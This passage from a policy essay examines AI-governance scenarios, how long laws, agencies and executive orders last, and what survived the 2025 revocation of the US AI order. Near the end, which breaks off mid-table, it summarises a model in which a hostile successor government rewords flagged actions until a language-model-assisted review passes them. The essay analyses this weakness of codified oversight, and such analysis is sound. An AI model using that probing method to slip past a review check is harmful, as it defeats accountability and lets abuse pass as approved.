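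GO-Science wrote the stories "policy off", with no new action by the British government. This lets officials test their own proposals against each future, though GO-Science admits that a government which does nothing until 2030 is implausible. Withdrawing a rule is also a government action, so the design excludes British reversals as well as new British rules. The restriction doesn't cover other governments, whose policies could have changed direction in any of the five stories.

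The five GO-Science futures hardly ever include a policy reversal. GO-Science lists 15 "turning points in 2025" that lead to these futures, including a chip shortage, a medical breakthrough and a collapse in AI investment. None of them is a government making or withdrawing a rule. The word "U-turn" appears twice in the stories, once about the use of AI and once about investment in it.

The set does include some weakening of AI governance. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source systems set off conflicts that make cooperation harder. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", heavily regulated industries want Britain to follow other countries that have changed their regulations, apparently to allow more automation. This half-sentence is the closest any of the five stories comes to a rollback. GO-Science also warns, in its policy notes on "AI Disappoints", that slow progress could lead policymakers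 to make AI a lower priority.

GO-Science's evidence chapter includes a good model of a reversal, the United States leaving the Paris climate agreement in 2020 and rejoining in 2021. The chapter discusses elections as targets for AI-generated disinformation but doesn't mention that they could change AI policy, although the period to 2030 included two American presidential elections.

### The OECD's grid and a view from 2036

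The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, built its scenarios entirely around governance, with "safety and responsibility" on one axis and "inclusion and access" on the other. This gives an ideal world with both, a worst case with neither, and two worlds that favor one at the expense of the other. Governments, business groups and trade unions discussed the futures of AI governance at a scenario-based meeting on October 15 and 16, 2024 (OECD, 2024). Scenarios from a group of outside experts were a key input (OECD, 2025).

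The OECD's outline of the grid gives the four worlds no dates or history, so the right entry is "silent". The axes were well chosen, though. The Paris summit statement, four months after the meeting, and the later New Delhi declaration both moved toward the world that favors access at the expense of safety. The grid includes both that world and the one governments started from, but it has no way to show a move between them.

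*Dateline 1st January 2036*, a story published as a blog post in June 2024, looks back on humanity's failure to govern its technology. One early warning is the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which hit as many as 300,000 computers in 150 countries. After each warning, people make excuses instead of improving governance. This account of the warnings is as one-way as the common assumption that disasters bring regulation, because governance never improves, even temporarily.

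| Scenario | Quoted evidence | Course of governance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science: Unpredictable Advanced AI | "a series of incidents and emerging conflicts between blocks of countries" | Cooperation weakens after a shock | Weakening after a crisis |
| GO-Science: AI Disrupts the Workforce | "as regulations change in other countries" | Cooperation stays low; some rules abroad seem to loosen | Possible rollback |
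| GO-Science: AI "Wild West" | "hard to reach a global consensus" | Cooperation stays low during a crisis | One-way (weak) |
| GO-Science: Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | "Some progress is made"; later, "progress on cooperation is slow" | Cooperation improves, then slows | One-way, with a slowdown |
| GO-Science: AI Disappoints | "a growing willingness to collaborate internationally" | Cooperation grows late in the decade | One-way (stronger) |
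| OECD: four worlds | "neither of these dimensions is achieved" (worst case) | None given | Silent |
| *Dateline 1st January 2036* | "paid them insufficient attention" | Warnings bring no correction | One-way (weak) |

Some of these results are debatable. The "Knife's Edge" story, for example, could count as a reversal if the disagreement over the newest systems also undid the earlier progress, but the text doesn't describe that happening. GO-Science does well on the last step of the check, because none of its five stories presents the state of governance in 2030 as permanent, and "Knife's Edge" ends with major upheavals still to come.

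### Two later sets

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published its national security scenarios in 2026, based on a workshop held on March 26, 2025, after the American revocation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organizers built them from three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow, how well people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. Governance appears mainly as a recommended response.

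The participants knew that policy had changed direction. One remarked that the conversation seemed to have moved away from safety since the Paris summit, but this was in the closing discussion, after the groups had finished with the scenarios. When the question came up of whether political change in the United States might shift its alliances, some participants answered that Canada could only hope to be on America's good side.

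The workshop did produce one example of a broken commitment. Participants imagined that the United States alone controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it agreed to destroy the system but secretly kept it. A coder would record this as a reversal in practice with no change in the text. The same group worried about "values lock-in", in which the system's owner comes to dominate laws and norms. Participants expected this outcome to last. It deserves a separate check because it assumes that no later government, court or rival could undo it.

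GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the British set and handles the period after 2030 much better. Each of its five new scenarios has an outlook to 2040, and GO-Science acknowledges that the real future could move from one scenario to another. In "Augmented Growth", for instance, legal and social limits keep people involved in most work in 2030, but GO-Science warns that those limits may not last through the following decade.

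The update also says that American policy had shifted from safety to a "growth-first" and unregulated approach. GO-Science published it on June 15, 2026, just after the June order and the export controls had made American policy stricter again. The passage was presumably finished before these events, but it still shows how easily a writer can notice one reversal and then treat the new direction as settled.

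### Why authors leave reversals out

In 2023, most of the material available to GO-Science was about new rules. All five entries in its table of governance initiatives are additions, among them UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the proposed EU AI Act. GO-Science wasn't optimistic about global cooperation, which scores no higher than 3 out of 5 in any of its scenarios, but it didn't imagine a government withdrawing a measure it already had. The OECD had less excuse for the same omission a year later, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 about two weeks before its October meeting and the Republican platform had promised since July to revoke Biden's order.

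The way authors select scenarios also makes reversals less likely to appear. Authors want a few clearly different futures, so they usually start from extremes. GO-Science calls its own pairs of extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification". If two futures reach the same end state, one steadily and the other after several swings, they look like duplicates and authors cut one. In June 2024, a member of the OECD's expert group proposed "mediocre futures", in which a few AI capabilities advance dramatically and little else changes (OECD, 2024). This would make the end states less dramatic, but it wouldn't add reversals unless authors also described how each future came about.

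Another habit is to end the story once a disaster has produced regulation. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents lead to better technical safety and unite allies around shared standards. There is some support for this, since Anthropic's announcement of Mythos probably led to the June 2026 order, but it is a mistake to assume that the response lasts once the alarm has passed. GO-Science's 2023 set was more varied, with two stories in which a crisis makes agreement harder.

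Authors may also avoid reversals because they don't want to name parties. This is hard to prove, since nobody explains why they left an event out. But civil servants have to work for whichever party wins, and the OECD would be speculating about its own members. In the 2026 British update, the passage on the American shift names neither Biden nor Trump. In "Transformation Economy", populist parties campaign against AI, which has become "the decisive political issue", yet no election follows. The policy-off rule explains part of this, because a British election might change British policy. Authors could include a reversal without naming a party by writing that "a new government" withdraws a rule.

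### Are end states only tools for testing policies?

Many authors would object to this check, because they built end states so that officials could test policies and never claimed to describe how the world would get there. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, for example, presents its scenarios as "jumping-off points" for planning, chosen partly for their diversity. GO-Science stresses that scenarios are never predictions.

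This defense holds when the result of a test depends only on conditions at the end date. Suppose an official wants to know whether the government could order a developer to recall a dangerous model in the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The strongest systems in that scenario are open source, so people worldwide already have copies, and a recall order to the original developer would achieve little. How often governments changed their rules before 2030 doesn't affect that answer.

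The defense fails when a policy needs years of continuity to work. For example, a government institute might have to evaluate the highly general system in "Knife's Edge". If the institute opened in 2026 and kept its funding, it would have about four years of experience by 2030. If one government closed it in 2027 and another reopened it in 2029, it would have a new staff and perhaps two years of experience in total. The end state is the same in both cases, but the institute could succeed at the evaluation in the first and fail in the second. GO-Science's worksheet for testing policies wouldn't reveal the difference, because it covers whether people in 2030 regard the policy as a success and who benefits from it, but not whether the policy has been in force the whole time.

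The defense is also weaker for scenarios that describe how their worlds come about. It applies fully to the OECD's grid, which makes no claim about how its four worlds arise, but only partly to GO-Science's scenarios, because GO-Science required each story to consider how the world might reach its end state.

GO-Science also recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backward to the steps that would lead there. It says the method helps people overcome "the human bias for assuming today is permanent". The worksheet includes questions about what needs to happen at each date and which steps are outside the officials' control, but none about whether a later government might undo an earlier step. An official could plan a testing law for 2027 and a regulator to enforce it by 2030 without considering whether the law would last that long.

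## How long rules last: evidence from political science

An official who plans a testing law for 2027 and a regulator to enforce it by 2030 needs to know how likely the law is to last until then. AI rules are too few and too new to estimate this from, but political scientists have studied how long American programs, agencies and executive orders survive. They usually use the hazard rate, the chance that a rule ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If that rate is h every year, the share of rules left after t years is (1 − h)^t. At a rate of 10 percent, 73 percent of rules are left after three years.

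### Federal programs and statutes

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed 2,059 federal programs and related each one's fate to the politics at its enactment and in later Congresses. In a typical year, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended. At 4.5 percent a year, 63 percent of programs would survive unaltered after ten years and 40 percent after twenty. The range matters more over twenty years, when a 4 percent rate would leave 44 percent of programs unaltered and a 5 percent rate would leave 36 percent.

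These figures don't fit the same paper's remark that every program changes within twenty years. For even 99 percent of programs to change in that time, the yearly rate would have to be about 21 percent, more than four times what the paper reports. The remark may cover smaller changes that the rate excludes. A scenario writer can use 4 to 5 percent a year for substantial changes, and should assume that even a surviving program won't stay exactly as Congress designed it.

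Research on laws themselves helps more with judging which ones are at risk than with estimating a yearly rate of change. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argued that Congress is more likely to revisit complex laws, because nobody can be sure of their effects at enactment, and divisive laws, because a later majority is more likely to include their opponents. A law on frontier models could easily be both complex and divisive. Ragusa and Birkhead, who studied congressional repeals from 1877 to 2012, found that repeals are more likely when a united party takes control after a long time in the minority.

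### Agencies

An early study by Herbert Kaufman understated how often government agencies end, because its sample left out every agency that was created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. The study found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which seemed to confirm scholars' long-held belief that agencies almost never did. Anyone who builds a sample of AI rules from those now in force will make the same mistake by leaving out the rules that have already been repealed.

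To avoid counting only survivors, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, including those that no longer existed. Of the 426 agencies, 251 (59 percent) had ended by the last year, though Lewis gives the share as 62 percent. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so an average of about 3.8 percent of agencies ended each year.

Lewis then estimated how political conditions changed the risk. The hazard rate was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Unified government, in which one party holds both the presidency and Congress, roughly doubled the rate. The rate rose most, more than tripling, when one party created an agency while in full control and the other party later gained full control. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to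 end as those created by executive action.

The American AI testing institute belongs to the group more exposed to termination, since the Commerce Department created it without a statute. Lewis does not count mere name changes as terminations, so the institute's renaming in 2025 would not qualify. Even a real termination may change less than it appears to. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board in the Transportation Department to carry out the remaining functions.

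### Executive orders

The main study of how long executive orders last is Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), a survival analysis of orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower found that an order is more likely to be revoked when the current president disagrees with the one who signed it, and less likely when it rests on recent statutory authority or was signed under divided government. She explains the last result by arguing that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes a more moderate order, which later presidents have less reason to undo. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she also attributes the durability of such orders to their higher quality and broader consensus.

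Biden's 2023 AI order doesn't fit this pattern. Republicans controlled the House when he signed it, so it should have lasted longer than average, but it lasted less than fifteen months. One case can't refute a statistical tendency, but this one suggests that disagreement between two presidents can easily outweigh the conditions under which an order was signed.

A related study, *Between Two Fires*, covers 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013, excluding ceremonial ones. Presidents revoked 32.9 percent of them and substantively amended 11.2 percent. An order's chance of being revoked in an average year was 1.1 percent. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the president faced a Congress controlled by the other party, and they also fell when the president was unpopular. Neither condition had the same effect on amendments. If the result holds, Trump is less likely to revoke orders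 after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but he could still amend them.

The estimates of political effects are fragile, however. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, repeated Thrower's 2017 analysis and found errors in the data, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. Her original method gave broadly similar results on the corrected data, but adding or removing control variables could make the main effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust to these changes. *Between Two Fires* uses a different statistical model on much the same records, so its figure for divided government deserves some of the same caution.

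A single order also inflates the count of how often presidents reverse active policy. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data.

Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) gives a much lower figure. Of 4,244 orders from Truman through Obama, later presidents reversed 508, or 12 percent. George W. Bush reversed the most, with 64, so the tally must exclude most of Reagan's 1986 batch. The average number of reversals per year was nearly the same after a change of party (7.8) as after a handover within a party (7.1), perhaps because most orders are routine and neither party objects to them.

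### Comparing the rates

The table converts the yearly rates into survival over time, assuming that each rate stays constant.

| Kind of policy | Event counted | Yearly rate | Left after 4 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal programs (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Alteration or death | 4.5% | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Federal agencies (Lewis) | Termination | 3.8% | 86% | 68% | 46% |
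| Executive orders (*Between Two Fires*) | Full revocation | 1.1% | 96% | 90% | 80% |

An executive order is not safer from a president than a program that Congress has written into law, although the table makes it look several times safer. The column of events shows that the program figure includes alterations, while the order figure counts only formal revocation. Presidents also have little reason to revoke an order that no longer does anything, so thousands of dormant orders remain on the books and lower the average revocation rate. *Between Two Fires* reports that half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were changed in some way, counting amendments and supersessions as well as revocations.

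A scenario writer therefore needs to decide which kind of event to model before choosing a rate for it. In the running example, an amendment that shortened the review window from 30 days to 14 would leave the United States in the voluntary state, but an amendment that made the review compulsory would move it out of that state. A count of revocations would include neither amendment.

### Why some policies are hard to undo

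Path dependence means that later options depend on the order and timing of earlier choices. In 2018 Trump moved the US embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem. Joe Biden said as a candidate that he wouldn't have moved it but wouldn't move it back either. Leaving the embassy in Tel Aviv had been a way to stay neutral between Israelis and Palestinians. Moving it back would have been a new decision, and a much more provocative one than keeping it there had been.

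The embassy is also one of Lowande and Poznansky's examples of what they call outcome immutability. Some policies produce results that a later order can't reverse, such as the sale of a building or the release of a secret. In 2015, for instance, President Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police, including tracked armored vehicles. Much of it was scrapped, and in Michigan the National Guard used old vehicles for target practice. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received.

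To test the idea more broadly, Lowande and Poznansky classified nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. They counted an order as hard to undo if it released assets the government couldn't recover, physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or staff to a specific purpose. Presidents revoked about 25 percent of all the orders, including 30 percent of the ordinary ones and 21 percent of those with hard-to-undo outcomes. The gap remained after they controlled for political conditions, although they inferred the outcomes from what each order directed rather than observing them.

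By this test, most AI orders are easy to undo. The 2023 and 2026 orders mainly told agencies to write reports, set standards and design procedures, which the study doesn't treat as immutable. An order that assigned federal land to data centers would probably count as immutable. So a scenario could reasonably have a new president cancel a testing framework within days but leave his predecessor's data centers running.

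Through policy feedback, a policy can create supporters, opponents or state capacity that affect whether it survives. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* uses federal cannabis policy as an example. The Obama administration told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that were legal under state law. Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, opposed legalization and withdrew the instructions in January 2018. Two years later, enforcement had not visibly resumed because the industry had grown and gained political allies.

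In Foster's model, a politician whose preferred policy is p behaves as if it were p + k_R − k_L, where k_R and k_L are the amounts that interest groups on the right and left spend on influence. Each group's budget depends on the policy already in place. If a president's order makes the left-leaning group richer, the group can spend more in the next round and may persuade even a hostile successor to keep the order.

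In the model, statutes outlast orders for a second reason. Groups strong enough to get a law through Congress are usually strong enough to defend it later, while weaker groups have to settle for an order and often lose it. Some of a statute's durability therefore comes from its supporters rather than its legal form. In a scenario where Congress narrowly passes an AI law during a panic, the law may not last as long as an average statute if its supporters are weak once the alarm has passed.

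The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that policy changes little for long periods while a small group of specialists and officials controls an issue. Then a shock or a new way of describing the problem draws wide attention, and policy changes a lot in a short time. Federal AI policy in 2026 looks like this, with a burst of changes between May 5 and June 12 after more than a year without a comparable step. A model with a constant hazard rate would spread such changes evenly over the years, so it will rarely get their dates right even if it gets the total right.

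### The Mexico City rule

The clearest case of regular alternation in American policy is the Mexico City rule, which denies US aid to foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion. Reagan introduced it in the mid-1980s, and his Republican successor, George H. W. Bush, kept it when he took office in 1989. Clinton rescinded it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama rescinded it, Trump restored and expanded it, Biden rescinded it, and Trump restored it again in January 2025. The presidency has changed party six times since the rule was introduced, and the rule has changed each time.

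Several conditions make this possible. A president can change the rule with a short memorandum, without Congress. The two parties hold firm and opposite positions on abortion. A new president can please supporters at once while giving up almost nothing. The rule also has little feedback, in Foster's terms, because neither introducing nor removing it has lastingly changed the strength of the groups on either side.

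The rule also shows how an average can mislead. Six changes in about 41 years is a yearly rate of roughly 15 percent. If that rate applied evenly, any four-year term would have a 48 percent chance of at least one change, whoever was president. In practice, a change has been very unlikely while the same party holds the White House and almost certain when the other party takes over. For a policy of this kind, scenario writers should estimate the chance of a change at each inauguration rather than in each year.

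Only part of the AI record resembles the Mexico City rule, since the 2024 testing agreements survived the change of party in 2025. The government's rules on secrecy may be a closer parallel. According to Good Authority, Carter replaced Nixon's order on classified information with a more open one, Reagan tightened the rules, Clinton loosened them, and Bush and Obama each changed them again. These presidents disagreed about how much to keep secret, but they all needed a classification system. If both parties come to accept that the government needs to test frontier models, each administration could likewise rewrite the terms but keep the testing.

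### Why the average order is a poor guide

Trump's January 2025 order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), ended Biden's AI order. It rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in total, according to *Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026), and more rescissions soon followed. A year later, The Washington Times (2026) counted 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders as revoked, which is 64 percent (the newspaper printed 62). The count may include some memoranda, but even a much lower share would be far above the 11 percent that Lowande and Poznansky give as the average chance that an order is revoked during the next presidential term.

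It is also far above the share of Obama's orders that Trump revoked on taking office in 2017. *Between Two Fires* reports that he revoked eleven. Obama had signed about 35 a year for eight years, so that was roughly 4 percent. The jump could mean that presidents of both parties will now revoke their predecessors' orders in bulk, or it could reflect one president's unusual hostility to another. The next change of party in the presidency will be the first good chance to tell which explanation is right.

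Prominent orders were already at greater risk. *Between Two Fires* finds that orders are more likely to be changed if they are on salient subjects, longer or more complex. Biden's AI order was prominent and very long, and the opposing party had promised to revoke it, so an average that includes thousands of orders on federal pay, land and office procedures has little bearing on it. But importance alone doesn't get an order revoked. Presidents revoked fewer of the hard-to-undo orders in Lowande and Poznansky's data than of the others, even though the hard-to-undo ones were rated more significant.

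Orders also seem most likely to be revoked in their first years. An 11 percent chance of revocation over a four-year term is about 2.9 percent a year, compared with 1.1 percent a year for orders of all ages in *Between Two Fires*. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods. Federal programs show the same tendency. A new program has few beneficiaries to defend it, and the people who fought its creation are often still in office.

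Some of this pattern arises because contested rules tend to be repealed sooner, leaving mostly routine ones. Suppose a government makes 100 rules. Fifty are contested and face a 20 percent yearly chance of repeal, and 50 are routine and face a 1 percent chance. In the first year the average chance of repeal is 10.5 percent. After ten years about 5 contested rules and 45 routine ones remain, and the average has fallen to about 3 percent, even though no rule has become safer. An old rule's survival is therefore good evidence that it was never very contested, but it doesn't prove that a contested rule becomes safe by lasting ten years.

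The evidence on age is weaker for agencies. Lewis's tests were inconclusive about how the risk changes over an agency's life, and he cites earlier work by Daniel Carpenter that found the risk doesn't simply rise or fall.

Nearly all AI rules are new, and several, such as the EU's high-risk duties and New York's RAISE Act, changed before they fully applied. At that stage companies have spent little on compliance and nobody has yet benefited from the rule, so postponing or weakening it upsets few people. A scenario should treat a new AI rule as more likely to change between its adoption and its first year in force than in later years.

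### Ranking AI instruments

The table ranks AI policy instruments from most to least durable. No study compares their durability directly. *Trump's executive orders can make change* (Thrower) ranks executive orders below laws and regulations, and the rest of the order is a judgment based on the studies above and on who can end each instrument.

| Instrument | AI example | Starting estimate for a scenario |
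|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | None yet for frontier models | 4–5% a year for substantial change; less for full repeal |
| State statute or EU regulation | SB 53; the AI Act | Similar, but higher until the main duties apply; add preemption for states |
| Final agency regulation | AI Diffusion Rule | Between a statute and a contested order |
| Agency without its own statute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About 5% a year; more under a president of the other party |
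| Contested executive order | The 2023 and June 2026 orders | Low under the president who signed it; about even odds during the term of a president from the other party |
| Agency guidance or framework | The August 2026 testing framework | No usable rate; at least as exposed as the order behind it |
| Company accord | The September 2026 accord | No usable rate; depends on continued pressure from the White House |
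| Summit declaration | Bletchley; New Delhi | Expect a new text at each summit |

The estimate that a contested order has even odds of being revoked lies between the 11 percent historical average for the next term and the 64 percent of Biden's orders that Trump revoked in a year. It is nearer the second figure because AI orders are prominent and mostly produce outcomes that are easy to undo. Most of the risk should fall in the first weeks of the new president's term. The estimate does not cover which way policy moves afterwards. A Democrat who revoked the June 2026 order in 2029 might replace it with stricter rules, such as mandatory testing.

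The estimate for agencies is Lewis's 3.8 percent average, adjusted upward because agencies without a statute end about twice as often as those with one. An act of Congress permanently establishing the center would be a reason to halve the rate.

Individual rules can differ greatly from this ranking. The AI Diffusion Rule was a formal regulation, which should have made it more durable than an executive order, but its timing mattered more than its legal form. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, and the Commerce Department rescinded it four months later.

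## What remains after a rule is withdrawn

Before President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the Biden administration reported that agencies had met the order's goals apart from a few 2025 deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Much of that work outlasted the order, so a scenario that records the whole order as "revoked" will be wrong about most of its parts.

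### The reporting duty and the testing institute

The duty to report on large models ended completely because it rested on the withdrawn order alone. The June 2026 order is at most a partial successor, since it lets developers refuse access. The idea of a computing threshold outlasted the duty. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule also used one, for exports of model weights, and California's SB 53 still uses the withdrawn order's 10²⁶ figure.

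The AI Safety Institute is still operating, under its third name. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency, and was to be industry's main contact for testing (NIST, 2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

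The latest name fits Trump's September order on terminology, so it is not evidence of a change in testing policy. Other agencies made similar changes. For example, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles.

Observers disagreed about the first renaming. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw no change in the core mission.

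The testing agreements support MacKenzie. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered models both before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson in May 2026 describing them as "ongoing", in updated form. The center had renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

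The center's list of duties gives Carvao some support. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center began as a safety institute, but it must now also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which means resisting some foreign safety rules.

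The center is also weaker than its agreements suggest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that staff have left and puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director became acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, so that claim is less certain than the lack of a permanent director.

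By November the center had also stopped publishing its research. In a letter of June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had objected to a reported order to stop publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The halt may not have been total at first, because NIST's page lists an assessment of a Chinese model published on June 16, a week after the press first reported the order. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This is policy feedback of the kind Foster describes, in that the center has gained defenders in the industry it tests and in the president's party, though they have not yet got it publishing again.

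The "voluntary" entry in the running example doesn't show that the testers now have less independence and publish less.

### Guidance, memos and staff

The 2023 order also asked NIST for guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. Companies follow such guidance by choice, so the revocation removed no legal duty to follow it, and companies that found it useful could keep using it. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main risk framework, which suggests the administration wanted to revise the framework rather than abandon it. NIST's wider work on evaluation has also continued. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

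The clearest case of replacement is a memo on how federal agencies themselves use AI. The White House budget office issued it in 2024 and replaced it in April 2025 with Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo keeps the chief AI officers, the council that coordinates them and the yearly inventories of AI uses. It also keeps minimum safeguards for high-impact systems, so agencies must still test these systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the two memos and finds the continuity more striking than the change.

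Some changes are significant, though. The old deadline for meeting the safeguards, December 1, 2024, had already passed when the new memo gave agencies until April 2026. The new list of high-impact uses omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. But agencies must now publicly disclose any waivers, and a companion memo on purchasing bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

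The memo probably survived in this form for two reasons that had little to do with Biden's order. First, the AI in Government Act of 2020, which a footnote in Vought's memo cites, required the budget office to issue such guidance. Withdrawing the old memo without a replacement would have left that duty unmet. Second, the inventories go back to an order from Trump's first term, so keeping them was partly a return to his own policy.

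The post of chief AI officer survived, but its purpose changed. At least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer by July 2024, according to Brookings. In April 2025 the White House described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of "layers of bureaucracy". The order's wider push to hire AI specialists is harder to trace. Some of those specialists probably left, since agencies dismissed many recently hired employees in early 2025 and the memo protects posts rather than the people in them.

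| Part of the 2023 arrangement | Condition in late 2026 | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for large models | Ended | The January 20, 2025 revocation |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed twice; less independent in practice | Commerce Department statement; NIST page |
| Testing agreements | Continued, with new terms and more companies | May 2026 announcement, in MeriTalk |
| NIST guidance | Continued as voluntary work, with revisions | AI Action Plan; NIST page |
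| Memos on agency use and purchasing | Replaced, with most safeguards kept | Vought; Brookings |
| Chief AI officers | Continued, with a new purpose | Vought; The White House |
| Wider hiring | Unknown | None |

### What persists outside government

Companies also keep some of what they built, such as the safety frameworks that several developers published after the Seoul summit. A company is likely to keep its compliance team after a federal repeal if California or the EU still requires the team's work. A developer that tests a model for serious risks to satisfy the AI Act will usually sell the same model in the United States, so Americans get some benefit from the European rule. Federal purchasing rules can similarly affect products sold to private customers, since vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private buyers, as Brookings notes.

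But a company can offer different products in different markets. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of uncertainty about regulation there. A scenario shouldn't assume that the strictest large market sets the standard everywhere.

Private practices may also be hard for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. The American and British institutes also test models, so "entirely" is too strong, but the American results no longer reach the public. If a federal rule ends and a company keeps its framework, the safest entry is "continued in text, practice unknown".

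### Why restoring a rule may not restore the protection

Hysteresis occurs when a system does not return to its earlier condition after the policy that changed it ends. The term comes from physics, where iron can stay magnetized after the magnet is gone. The surviving agreements and memos are an example that favors oversight. Loosening a rule can also have lasting effects, which a later government can't undo just by restoring the rule.

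If a president restored the reporting duty word for word in January 2029, officials would start receiving reports on new models but would have no required record of training runs from the previous four years. The threshold would also cover different models. If improved methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in January 2029. Its developer would no longer have to report it, even though it would be just as capable. Drafters could prevent this by lowering the threshold, but only if they noticed the problem.

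A government can reopen a testing center in a day, but replacing lost staff takes longer. Experienced testers may have taken other jobs, and their replacements have to learn how to test models much more capable than those of 2025. Trust may take even longer to rebuild. A developer that shares an unreleased model with scientists may hesitate if the results could go to a White House office, and may still hesitate after a new president promises independence. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened, and OpenAI's support for the center suggests otherwise.

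Money already spent also weakens a restored rule. A company that has trained a model and built products on it will fight a safeguard that means starting again, and lawmakers often respond by exempting existing systems, as the EU's high-risk rules do for systems already on the market. Released model weights are the extreme case, because a new law can't retrieve the copies. Lowande and Poznansky found the same outcome immutability in some executive orders, except that here the irreversible act occurs while the rule is absent.

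### A model of oversight that a successor can exploit

What survives a rule's withdrawal isn't always protective. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models how the procedures that make government use of AI accountable could help a later government abuse it. The paper covers agencies' own decisions, such as who receives a benefit or which firm to investigate, not rules for frontier developers.

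An agency that uses a language model for such decisions has to defend them in court and to auditors. It therefore turns the model's uncertain outputs into fixed criteria, records and a verdict of pass or flag on each proposed action. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface", a term that has nothing to do with aligning AI to human values. A successor with bad intentions inherits this boundary. Its officials can submit a questionable action and, if it is flagged, reword it until it passes. In an older bureaucracy they would have had to persuade many people, any of whom could refuse or leak.

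The model has three stages. Legislators and agencies first set safeguards. Institutions then choose the scale of AI-assisted review, x, and its degree of codification, s, meaning how standardized and repeatable the verdicts are. Finally, a successor takes over, who is autocratic with probability δ and otherwise democratic. An autocrat can break the rules openly, which succeeds with probability F₀, or stay formally within them, which succeeds with probability

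p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability without any standardized system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. The probability that at least one route succeeds is F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ). Codification lowers F₀ because records expose open violations, but it raises p.

An invented example shows the conflict. Let x = 0.5, μ₀ = 0.1 and η = 1, and let F₀ = 0.4(1 − s)², so that early codification deters the most open abuse.

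| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 46% |
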